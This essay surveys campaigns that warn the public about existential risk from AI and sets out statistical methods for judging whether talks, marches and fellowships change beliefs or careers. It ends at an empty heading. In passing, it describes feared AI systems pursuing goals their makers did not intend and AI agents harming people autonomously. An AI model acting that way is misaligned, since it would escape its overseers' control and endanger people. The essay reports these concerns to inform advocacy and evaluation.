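# Public awareness campaigns about existential risk from AI: what events achieve and how to evaluate them

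## What the campaigns are and what they aim at

Public awareness campaigns about existential risk from AI are organised efforts to persuade people outside the field that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Campaign groups, research institutes and funders run them, mostly through talks, conferences, workshops, courses and protests. Most of this activity is recent. The Existential Risk Observatory started in Amsterdam in May 2021 to inform the public debate, which it thought researchers were neglecting because they put research first. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, followed in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is older and became known for its technical work, but it now puts policy and communications first (MIRI, 2024).

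Campaigners fear loss of control above all. Companies are building systems that act more and more independently, and nobody can yet guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often speaks at these events, says the danger is serious when a system has a goal that people did not intend, enough capability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Campaigners take the warning to people outside the industry because they do not expect those inside it to stop. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, people inside the AI companies tend to understand the risk but are caught in a race, because the best model earns the most money and states want the strategic advantage. A government could end the race, and campaigners think governments act when voters press them to. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory,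 considers low public awareness a major reason why bills such as SB 1047, a California proposal on AI safety, did not become law. Some other campaigners do not think awareness is what is missing.

### Who the events are for

Public talks and protests address citizens. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. In November 2026 several hundred people joined a PauseAI march in London from the BBC to the entrance of Downing Street, where the prime minister works. Speakers called on the government to regulate AI more strictly, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci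 yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

Although talks and marches share an audience, a talk is meant to change the minds of the people in the room, while a march can influence people who don't attend but see it pass, read about it or have to answer its demands. PauseAI expects protests to raise awareness and support, bring in new members and strengthen the sense of community among existing ones. It adds that even small protests can get good media coverage because the subject is fairly new, though this advantage presumably fades over time.

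Invitation conferences are for experts and officials. One organiser, AI Safety Connect, held a meeting called "Governing at the Speed of AI" at UN Headquarters in September 2026, during the General Assembly. It invited about 300 heads of state, ministers, diplomats, technology executives and researchers (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). The group had also met alongside the General Assembly a year earlier, and *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes that meeting's purpose as collaboration across countries and sectors. An organiser who can persuade a minister directly doesn't need to persuade voters first, at least if the minister is free to act.

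Organizers use workshops and courses to find possible recruits. Noah Wilson took one of BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses in 2025 and finished with a small study of how short explanatory texts affect people's concern about AI. Fellowships are a later step in recruitment, and pay people to work on AI risk for a time. Matthew Khoriaty recently turned down a software job at Amazon, at nearly $200,000 a year, to take a fellowship with the nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay.

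Khoriaty told this story at a picnic that the reporter Meghan McCarty Carino visited for Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026). The event is hard to classify. The organiser had picked a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that staff of the two companies might meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, including a researcher at a software company and a man who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI. Many gatherings mix audiences like this, so it is safer to classify an event by what its organiser wanted from it than by its name.

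### From attendance to policy

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which organisers expect an event to reduce the risk. Organisers word it differently, but most versions fit one sequence:

reach → awareness → belief → salience → action or career change → policy or research

Reach is the number of people who encounter the event, in person or through the news. Awareness means knowing that AI is said to pose an existential risk, even if the person thinks the claim is nonsense. Belief is how probable or serious the person judges the risk to be. Salience is how important the person considers the issue compared with others. After that, some people take political action (they sign, write to a legislator, vote or march), which organisers hope will lead to policy. Others change their studies or jobs, which should lead to more research or better-drafted rules.

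PauseAI follows the political branch. It wants an international treaty, which it says requires public awareness, then public support, then a feeling of responsibility among politicians. It also proposes a shortcut that doesn't depend on mass support, which is to lobby Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train large models, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines, so a halt at any one of the three would halt the industry. The Existential Risk Observatory (2022) also had the other branch in mind, since it expected a livelier public debate to increase the talent available. Some people pursue both. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her degree at the University of Leicester on hold to write about AI safety. She also hands out leaflets and gives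 public presentations for PauseAI, and she helped to organise an emergency protest.

Salience, meaning how important people consider an issue relative to others, is easy to overlook. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and argues for mobilising it, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Someone who ranks AI this low may believe it could cause human extinction and still vote on other issues, such as the cost of living.

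An event can succeed at one link and fail at the next. Suppose that 300 people attend a talk and 100 of them leave thinking extinction is more likely than they did before. In the following months, four of those hundred write to their member of parliament and one applies for a course. The organisers could truthfully report 300, 100 or 5. The talk did well at changing beliefs, but 95 of the people it persuaded took no action. Whether five is a poor return depends on the aim. Four letters will have little effect on a parliament, while one good researcher might be worth many times what the hall cost to hire. A march of 300 people who were already convinced changes none of their minds, but all 300 take action.

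Officials may also be convinced by a campaign without supporting it publicly. In mid-2025, Soares reported that some members of the US Congress had praised his book in private but that none of them would endorse it in public. If their praise was sincere, the book had convinced them, and something other than disbelief kept them from endorsing it.

People don't all pass through the links in order. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a London march in February 2026 where some picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were scraping their work. Another marcher, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. A head count at such an event shows how many people acted, but it provides little evidence of how many accept the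 claim that the organisers most want to spread.

### Saying it plainly, starting nearer home, or recruiting a few

Organisers disagree about which part of this chain to target and what message to use. One camp, which includes MIRI and PauseAI, wants to state the extinction risk plainly to everyone. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believes that nothing less will prevent disaster, so it would make little sense for it to talk only about smaller dangers.

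Soares (2025) makes the fullest case for courage, by which he means naming the real problem in plain words, and he thinks a speaker can do that politely. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is addressed especially to people who work in AI policy. Soares argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief invites them to treat it as shameful. He sees no need for shame, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and leading researchers have voiced the concern, many of them in a joint statement in 2023. He recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official answered that his own worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

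Soares also thinks understatement backfires. SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder one might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both readings.

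His better evidence is the response to the book. The authors approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, who wrote that he was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction but that the proposals deserved serious consideration. The book's website reprints his statement under *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. This is a good response to a book with so blunt a title. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and somebody who agrees to endorse a book has given the argument far more time than most voters will. The endorsements are therefore evidence of what well-placed people will tolerate hearing, but weak evidence about the general public.

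The next camp disagrees about how to address the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, want campaigns to lead with harms that people already feel or can easily picture. They accept that the extinction risk is real, but say that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement. They blame three habits of mind: people push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of runaway progress unrealistic, and they engage poorly with anything unconnected to their own lives. They argue that stories about children, jobs and relationships avoid all three problems, and in the paper's own message test, with 1,063 respondents, jobs and children did better than extinction. They expect that once AI matters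 to enough voters, politicians will face what the paper calls "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks.

One counterexample is *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, which the paper itself counts as a success in mobilising the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the subject was not abstract to viewers in 1983, who knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. The reply is reasonable, but the opposing view could still be right. If people can take in an extinction threat once they have seen a small version of it, an alarming enough AI incident might make the threat from AI concrete, as Hiroshima did for nuclear war.

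The harder question for this strategy is whether anger about one harm leads to policy on another. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder, discusses this through the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. Her father's campaign began with what Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and the founder credits it with helping to bring about the Online Safety Act, a much broader law that regulators can extend. The founder argues that a law about chatbots and children could similarly introduce testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which frontier AI also needs, but admits that this overlap is the "least proven claim" in the argument. The founder also praises the campaign group ControlAI for using the extinction argument to win public backing for AI safety measures from over a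 hundred British parliamentarians. This version of the strategy is therefore meant for mass audiences, and it accepts using the extinction argument directly with officials.

Other groups lead with present harms because they care about those harms themselves, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues raise them partly to get the larger danger onto the agenda. Pull the Plug, a British campaign, calls for citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a London march on 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage, copyright theft and harm to marginalised groups as reasons to march, and does not mention extinction.

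The remaining strategy is to concentrate on a few people who are likely to work on the problem. Course and fellowship providers such as BlueDot Impact and Pivotal use it, as do funders of capacity building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field. The argument for it is that few people can do the research or draft workable rules, so one who spends a career on the problem may contribute more than a large audience that only becomes worried. It also doesn't require the general public to find the danger plausible or to put it ahead of everyday concerns such as rent.

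One objection comes from Wilson, a BlueDot student who finished the course convinced that market pressure makes technical research alone unlikely to catch up before somebody builds an AI as capable as a person. He argues that researchers need more time, and that only public and political pressure can give it to them. If he is right, recruitment without outreach brings people into a field that will run out of time. But outreach without recruitment would be just as serious a mistake if public pressure arrived and nobody knew what a good rule would look like, so funders have a reason to support some of each.

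In practice, groups borrow from one another. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* teaches supporters to start with concerns the other person already has, such as public safety or the environment, and lead from there to extinction. PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised the February 2026 march in London. The press release from PauseAI (2026) presented it as a demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, but speakers along the route also talked about corporate power. In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Its page quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%.

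## How to tell whether an event changed anything

All of these strategies assume that events cause something that would not have happened otherwise, which evaluators call the counterfactual effect. Suppose that 40 of the 300 people at a talk write to their member of parliament in the following month. If 35 of them would have written anyway, because they already belonged to a campaign group, the counterfactual effect is five letters. Organisers can't observe what attendees would have done if they had stayed at home, so they have to estimate it from what other people did.

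*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) argues that a job placement adds to a field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. If the employer had an equally good second candidate, the programme has changed who does the work but not how much gets done. A programme can also help people enter the field sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, replied that this is mainly what MATS tries to do for talented people. An evaluator who only checked where people worked after five years would miss this effect, so Thomas-Walters suggests comparing how long people take to find their first job.

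### Why the usual numbers don't show it

Attendance measures reach, and satisfaction scores measure whether people enjoyed themselves. A room full of people who already agreed with the speaker might well give the highest scores. Asking attendees whether the event changed their plans addresses the counterfactual directly, but to answer, they have to imagine their lives without the event, and people seem to be bad at this. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' own assessments of a US job-training programme with experimental estimates of its effects and found that the two were unrelated. Participants rated the programme more highly when they had received more help from it, and when their situation had improved since they joined. They may have been crediting the programme with improvements that would have happened anyway, and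 somebody who was already drifting towards AI safety could easily do the same after a conference.

Questions about future plans are also unreliable, because people answer them while still in a good mood from the event and often don't follow through.

Even so, most of the published evidence on recruitment is of this kind. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the more open programmes. 46% of its alumni answered its survey, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is such a weak answer. In the same report, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a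 sign that many were motivated enough to enter the field on their own. That is plausible, but people might also be willing to work unpaid because they expect the fellowship to make a large difference to them.

### Four sources of error

Selection bias arises because the people who attend an event, or who answer a survey about it, differ from those who don't. People who give up a Saturday for a workshop on AI risk are more likely than their neighbours to apply for AI safety jobs, whether or not the workshop takes place. A simple comparison of attendees with non-attendees therefore adds two things together:

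observed difference = effect of the event on attendees + difference that would have existed anyway

A demand effect occurs when respondents give the answer they think the organiser wants. For example, somebody who has just applauded the speaker may tick "more worried than before" out of politeness. Drop-out can bias follow-up surveys, because the people who stop answering are rarely a random sample. If 30 of 100 course graduates go back to their old jobs and ignore the six-month email, the organiser will report only on the 70 who stayed interested.

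Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a workshop for 20 people raised the number of career changes from one to two, it would have doubled the number, but nobody could distinguish this from luck. Low power is common in this field. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise a 2023 conference in Australia for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), surveyed 78 attendees and non-attendees before the event and six months later. They found no significant effect on attitudes or behaviour. A reader then calculated that a study of this size had only 22.8% power to detect a shift of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, equivalent to one respondent in five moving up a level, so the survey would probably have missed a real effect of that size. Reaching the conventional target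 of 80% would have taken about 200 people in each group.

### The designs, from weakest to strongest

An exit survey, which attendees fill in as they leave, is the weakest design. Without an earlier measurement or a comparison group, it can't rule out any of these errors. It can still show who came and whether they understood the main claim.

A before-and-after survey, like the one at the Harvard talk, at least shows whether attendees' answers changed. If both surveys take place on the same evening, outside news is unlikely to explain the change. If they are six months apart, it becomes a likely explanation, especially because AI is in the news every week. At either interval, the design can't rule out that attendees gave the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and a survey at the end of the evening doesn't show how long the change lasts.

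Difference-in-differences deals with outside news by adding people who didn't attend. The evaluator surveys both groups twice and subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

If attendees' average concern rises from 6.0 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale, while a comparison group's rises from 5.0 to 5.6, the estimated effect is 0.4. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is often doubtful. Before the Australian conference, attendees had 12.9 friends in the movement on average, against 4.9 in the comparison group, and Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that more of them were students. Students close to graduation will apply for more jobs in the next six months than settled professionals, whether or not they attend a conference. The method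 can also underestimate an event's effect. People may sign up when their interest is at its peak. It would normally fall afterwards, so an event that kept it steady would appear to have done nothing.

Organisers who select from applications could get better evidence by comparing the last people they admitted with the first they turned down. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, the evaluator plots later outcomes against application scores and looks for a jump at the cutoff, assuming that an applicant who scored 71 is much like one who scored 69. It needs no new event and perhaps no survey, since Thomas-Walters proposes taking old scores from the programmes' files and checking public profiles to see who works in AI safety 18 months later. An organiser could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering, so Thomas-Walters recommends publicly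 registering the outcomes and method beforehand, and having someone who doesn't know who attended classify the careers. The design also can't be used to estimate an event's effect on the strongest applicants, who score far above the cutoff.

People who won a place but could not come are a still better comparison group, because they passed the same selection as those who attended. However, someone who cancels after getting a new job or losing interest would have had a different future anyway, so the ideal reason for missing the event is one unrelated to the person. For example, the American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because of Hurricane Isaac. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) followed the papers on the programme. They used difference-in-differences,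 with another large political science meeting that had never been cancelled as the comparison. They estimated that presenting at the conference raised a paper's chance of being cited within four years by about five percentage points. Fodor and Tidmarsh also looked for people who had been unable to use their places, but a conference of about 300 had too few. A central body that supports many conferences could collect such cases over several years.

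Choosing attendees by lottery from qualified applicants removes selection bias, because those who get a place and those who don't then differ only by chance before the event, including in motivation and ambition. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a two-day mentoring workshop that had more applicants than places. The organisers removed unsuitable applications and drew lots within each research area. The researchers followed 365 women from six rounds of the workshop for between four and fourteen years, mostly through public records, and lost track of only seven. Attending raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by an estimated 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 74% in the sample. The standard error was 5.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 22. Still,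 this is good evidence that a short event can change careers and that organisers can find out whether it did. However, the women were already in the profession, whereas many AI safety workshops try to bring people in from outside.

People who lose a lottery may still attend later, which makes the two groups more alike. Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again in later years and 28 got in. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared people by the result of their first draw and adjusted for how much the draw had changed attendance. If every winner and 17% of the losers attend in the end, winning raises attendance by 83 percentage points instead of 100, so the evaluator divides the raw difference in outcomes by 0.83.

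Assigning places by lottery doesn't prevent drop-out either. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to work in animal protection, held lotteries among 134 applicants for a careers call and 321 applicants for an online course, turning down half of each group. Its paper, *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, presents the results as tentative evidence of benefits, but people who had been turned down were less likely to complete the follow-up survey. The research group Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers had also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids both drop-out and survey answers meant to please. The LinkedIn data are probably the better source for career outcomes, although 7.5 to 13 months is a short time for careers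 to change.

With random invitation, the organiser draws names from a whole population, such as the electoral roll, invites half of them and surveys both halves. This can show what an event does to people who would never have applied, as long as some of them accept, whereas a lottery among applicants only includes people who wanted to attend. The people left out also haven't been turned down, so they have no refusal to resent. Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public are briefed on a policy question and discuss it, come close to this design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on rules for automated decisions, which compared 202 participants from across the United States with control groups. Stanford CDDRL describes an earlier one on AI in public services, run as an experiment with a control group and surveys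 before and after.

The drawback is that most people decline invitations. If one in ten accepts, an effect of five percentage points on those who attend shrinks to half a point across everybody invited, and the study needs far more people to detect it. All these designs can also miss part of an event's effect if they compare individuals. A march is partly for people who only read about it, and they may be in both groups. To measure the effect on them, an evaluator would have to compare whole towns or constituencies.

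### The dispute over drawing lots

Few organisers want to turn away good applicants at random. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a modest version, in which a large conference would pick about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance and admit half of them at random. It would then pay both halves to answer a survey six months later. One attendee objected that the people who gain most are probably nowhere near the borderline. Accepting thirty people too many and then dropping thirty at random from everyone accepted would be more informative, but those dropped might include speakers and volunteers, which would spoil the event for everybody else.

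Kidd made a stronger case against a lottery at MATS. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors only want to work with the best applicants. Mentors might leave if the programme assigned them fellows at random. The results of a lottery would also take 6 to 18 months.

The point about mentors seems right to me for fellowships of this kind, but it hardly applies to a course or conference, where nobody has to spend months working with one attendee.

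If only a few years remain, 18 months is a long wait, but funders also have less time to correct a mistake about which programmes work. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favours the retrospective comparison around the cutoff, which doesn't require anyone to take a fellow they didn't choose.

Supporters of lotteries also doubt that organisers can tell good applicants apart as finely as they think. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The ratings hardly moved on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average". If rankings are this noisy, a draw among applicants with similar scores sacrifices little accuracy in selection. Organisers can admit the few outstanding applicants and all the speakers first, then draw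 lots for the remaining places. They learn less about the event's effect on the outstanding applicants, but don't have to run the event without them.

Disappointment is a more awkward objection because it can distort the evidence as well as upset applicants. If a refusal discourages people from working on AI risk, they will do worse than if the event had never existed, and comparing attendees with them will make the event look better than it is. A lottery changes which applicants an oversubscribed event refuses, but not how many. Losing a draw may also hurt less than being judged not good enough, provided that organisers explain the rules in advance. The economics workshop's organisers told all applicants that they had chosen at random among those eligible, and about a quarter of the losers applied again. Lotteries don't seem to deter applicants in general, either. Thomas, Barnett and Emond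 report in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* that applications for the academy's small research grants rose after it began using a lottery in 2022. But that is a before-and-after comparison, and missing a grant is different from missing an event that one's friends attend.

### What 400 applicants can show

Suppose a workshop has 400 qualified applicants and draws lots for 200 places. Two years later, 30 of the attendees (15%) work in the field, compared with 20 of the applicants who missed out (10%). Most organisers would be delighted if one workshop led to ten extra people working in the field.

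Chance alone could easily produce such a gap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, which here means roughly 6.5 points. The observed five points fall short. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, a trial of this size will reach significance only about one time in three, so its power is about 33%. To raise the power to 80%, the organisers would need about 680 people in each group. The proposal to randomise sixty borderline applicants would have a power of about 9% for an effect of this size, though it might do better with outcomes that vary less than careers do.

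Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. With 200 people per group, a result is significant only if the measured gap is at least about 6.5 points, which is 30% more than the true effect of five. If organisers publish only their significant results, readers will overestimate what workshops achieve.

Pooling several events would increase the power. Four workshops of this size would provide 800 people per group and a power of about 86%. Each workshop would run its own lottery, and the evaluator would compare winners with losers within each one before averaging the differences, so that a workshop with unusually strong applicants didn't bias the result. The organisers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as working in the field and when to check. A pooled estimate shows only whether such workshops work on average, so it can hide one excellent workshop among three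 useless ones. Ginther and colleagues needed six rounds over ten years to reach 365 people, but several AI safety programmes running at once could reach that number much sooner.

Pooling helps less if most of the value comes from very few people. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports conferences like the Australian one, think this is true of their events. If a trial had 200 people in each group and one attendee founded an important research organisation because of the workshop, the result would be one founder against none, which could easily be chance. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only with six founders against none. Averaging career outcomes would also miss the founder's impact, because the new organisation would count as one more job.

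For effects like these, evaluators also have to trace individual cases. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. His statement is a self-report, but it is specific enough to check. An evaluator could ask when the founders met, whether they had already applied for money, and what their colleagues and funders think they would have done otherwise. If a participant took an ordinary job instead of founding an organisation, the evaluator could ask the hiring manager who the next candidate was. Evaluators would also need to look just as hard for founders among the rejected applicants, because if those applicants start organisations at the same rate, the success stories are evidence of good selection.

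## Awareness of the risk and what raises it

Claims that the public is becoming more aware of the risk usually rest on national polls, and the results depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That summer, the Existential Risk Observatory had asked roughly 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Without being prompted, 34% listed AI. Quinnipiac measured prompted concern, which is agreement with a worry that somebody else has raised, while the Observatory measured unprompted awareness, which is whether people connect AI with extinction on their own.

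### Who names AI without being asked

The Observatory has asked US adults this question five times, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It counts respondents as aware if they list AI or something close to it, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

| Survey | Share naming AI | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
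| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3 to 17 |

The intervals assume 300 respondents each time and allow only for chance. For the rise from 15% to 24%, the standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the nine points, from roughly 3 to 15. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the whole climb since 2022, but the size of each step is very uncertain, and between 2023 and 2024 there may have been no rise at all.

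Barten, the Observatory's director, suspects that awareness grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. The share did grow faster after December 2025, by about 1.25 points a month, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous 20 months. But with samples this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Barten also says that the 34% is not "a very meaningful number" by itself. Some respondents don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. Careless answers distort the trend less than the level if they are about equally common in each survey. The choice of panel could be a bigger problem. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This might exaggerate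 the trend as well as the level, since YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern has grown since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives.

The question also measures more than awareness. It asks what respondents believe could happen, so someone who has heard the warning and thinks it is nonsense will leave AI off the list. So will someone who takes it seriously but considers three other dangers more likely. Readers made the second point in the comments on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Barten agreed in principle but doubted it mattered much, because he thought very few people had three other serious extinction worries.

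British data suggest it does matter. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 adults and weighted the answers to match the population. The great majority filled all three places. Climate change was on 58% of lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on 42%, pandemics on 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids on 25%. Only 9% named AI. With most lists full, AI's share could rise simply because people had stopped worrying about something else. Rethink Priorities suspected this effect among Reform UK voters, who were the most likely to name AI but much less likely than others to name climate change.

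A random sample of Americans gave a figure close to the British one, although the question was different. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. About 17% of them mentioned losing control of the technology. Since 57% of adults had rated the risks as high, that is roughly one adult in ten. A larger share of the same group, 27%, feared that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships.

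### How much prompting changes the answer

Even a list of options changes how many people name AI. In 2023, YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. AI got 17%, nearly twice its unprompted share in the Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change got a smaller share with YouGov's list (38%) than without one (58%). This is partly because YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average instead of three, which makes AI's higher score more striking.

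Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI themselves but find the danger plausible when they see it in print, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The first explanation would call for campaigns that tell people about the danger, and the second for campaigns in which respectable people talk about it openly, as Soares wants speakers to do.

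Direct questions produce even higher figures, but these vary widely with the wording. In an October 2025 survey by Yahoo News and YouGov, 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. About seven months later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The gap probably reflects differences in wording, answer options or respondents, since fear is unlikely to have halved while unprompted awareness was rising. Answers also depend on the time horizon. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that *Effective AI Outreach* quotes, 9% of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

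Questions about concern are even harder to interpret, because a person can be very concerned about an outcome either because it is likely or because it would be terrible, even if unlikely. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans in 2026 were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, when the question didn't name one. In 2025, 43% had been concerned about AI doing so. Anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about "a technology" doing so, so naming AI apparently brings some of the worry to mind.

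Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore a poor measure of how many people have absorbed the campaigners' argument. It includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm autonomously, which is mostly what campaigners who warn about loss of control have in mind.

Prompted concern and unprompted awareness don't necessarily move together. YouGov (2023) found 43% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race, and YouGov (2025) found the same share, after a dip in between. Over roughly the same period, the Observatory's figure for unprompted awareness rose from between 12% and 15% to 24%. If both trends are real, more people were thinking of AI unprompted, but the share who would express concern when asked had hardly changed.

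### What an article or a video does

The Observatory also tested whether media coverage can lead people to list AI as a possible cause of extinction. These experiments are early work, small and without control groups. The first, in December 2022, consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed three possible causes of extinction, read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI, then answered the question again. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, which the researchers counted as a success. The average was 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

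These results are weaker evidence than they seem. A demand effect is likely when people answer the same question again straight after a video about AI and extinction. They could write "AI" just because they remember the video. The scoring rule also inflates the results, because it counts every move up the list as a success and doesn't subtract the moves down. Some people would change their order if they answered twice in ten minutes without watching a video, and a control group would have shown how many. The average probability is a better measure in this respect, because rises and falls can cancel out.

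The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven items and 350 Americans, 50 for each item. An article in *The Economist* changed the lists of 52% of its readers. The figure was 48% for each of the items from CNBC and CNN and for an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. The difference between 52% and 48% is only two people, but the gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is probably real. The Observatory suggested that trust was the reason, since more than 80% of participants trusted the higher-scoring outlets to some degree, compared with an average of under 60% for Fox News.

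But each outlet also ran different material, and the results for two *Time* articles cast doubt on trust as the main explanation. Yudkowsky's essay raised readers' average estimate of the extinction risk by 11 percentage points, while an article by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it by only about 4. Both groups of readers knew they were reading *Time*, so the difference must come from the articles, from the readers who happened to get each one, or from chance. The Observatory deserves credit for publishing a result in which its own director's article came near the bottom.

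Neither experiment included a follow-up survey. The first paper mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but applying that finding to these participants is a guess.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Effective AI Outreach* concludes that brief educational materials can raise awareness and concern, which agrees with the Observatory's results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that after AI experts read short pieces on AI safety, they were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. The changes were too small, given the data, to establish an effect. Experts may be harder to persuade because many have already heard the arguments, which may be new to members of the public.

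### What caused the rise

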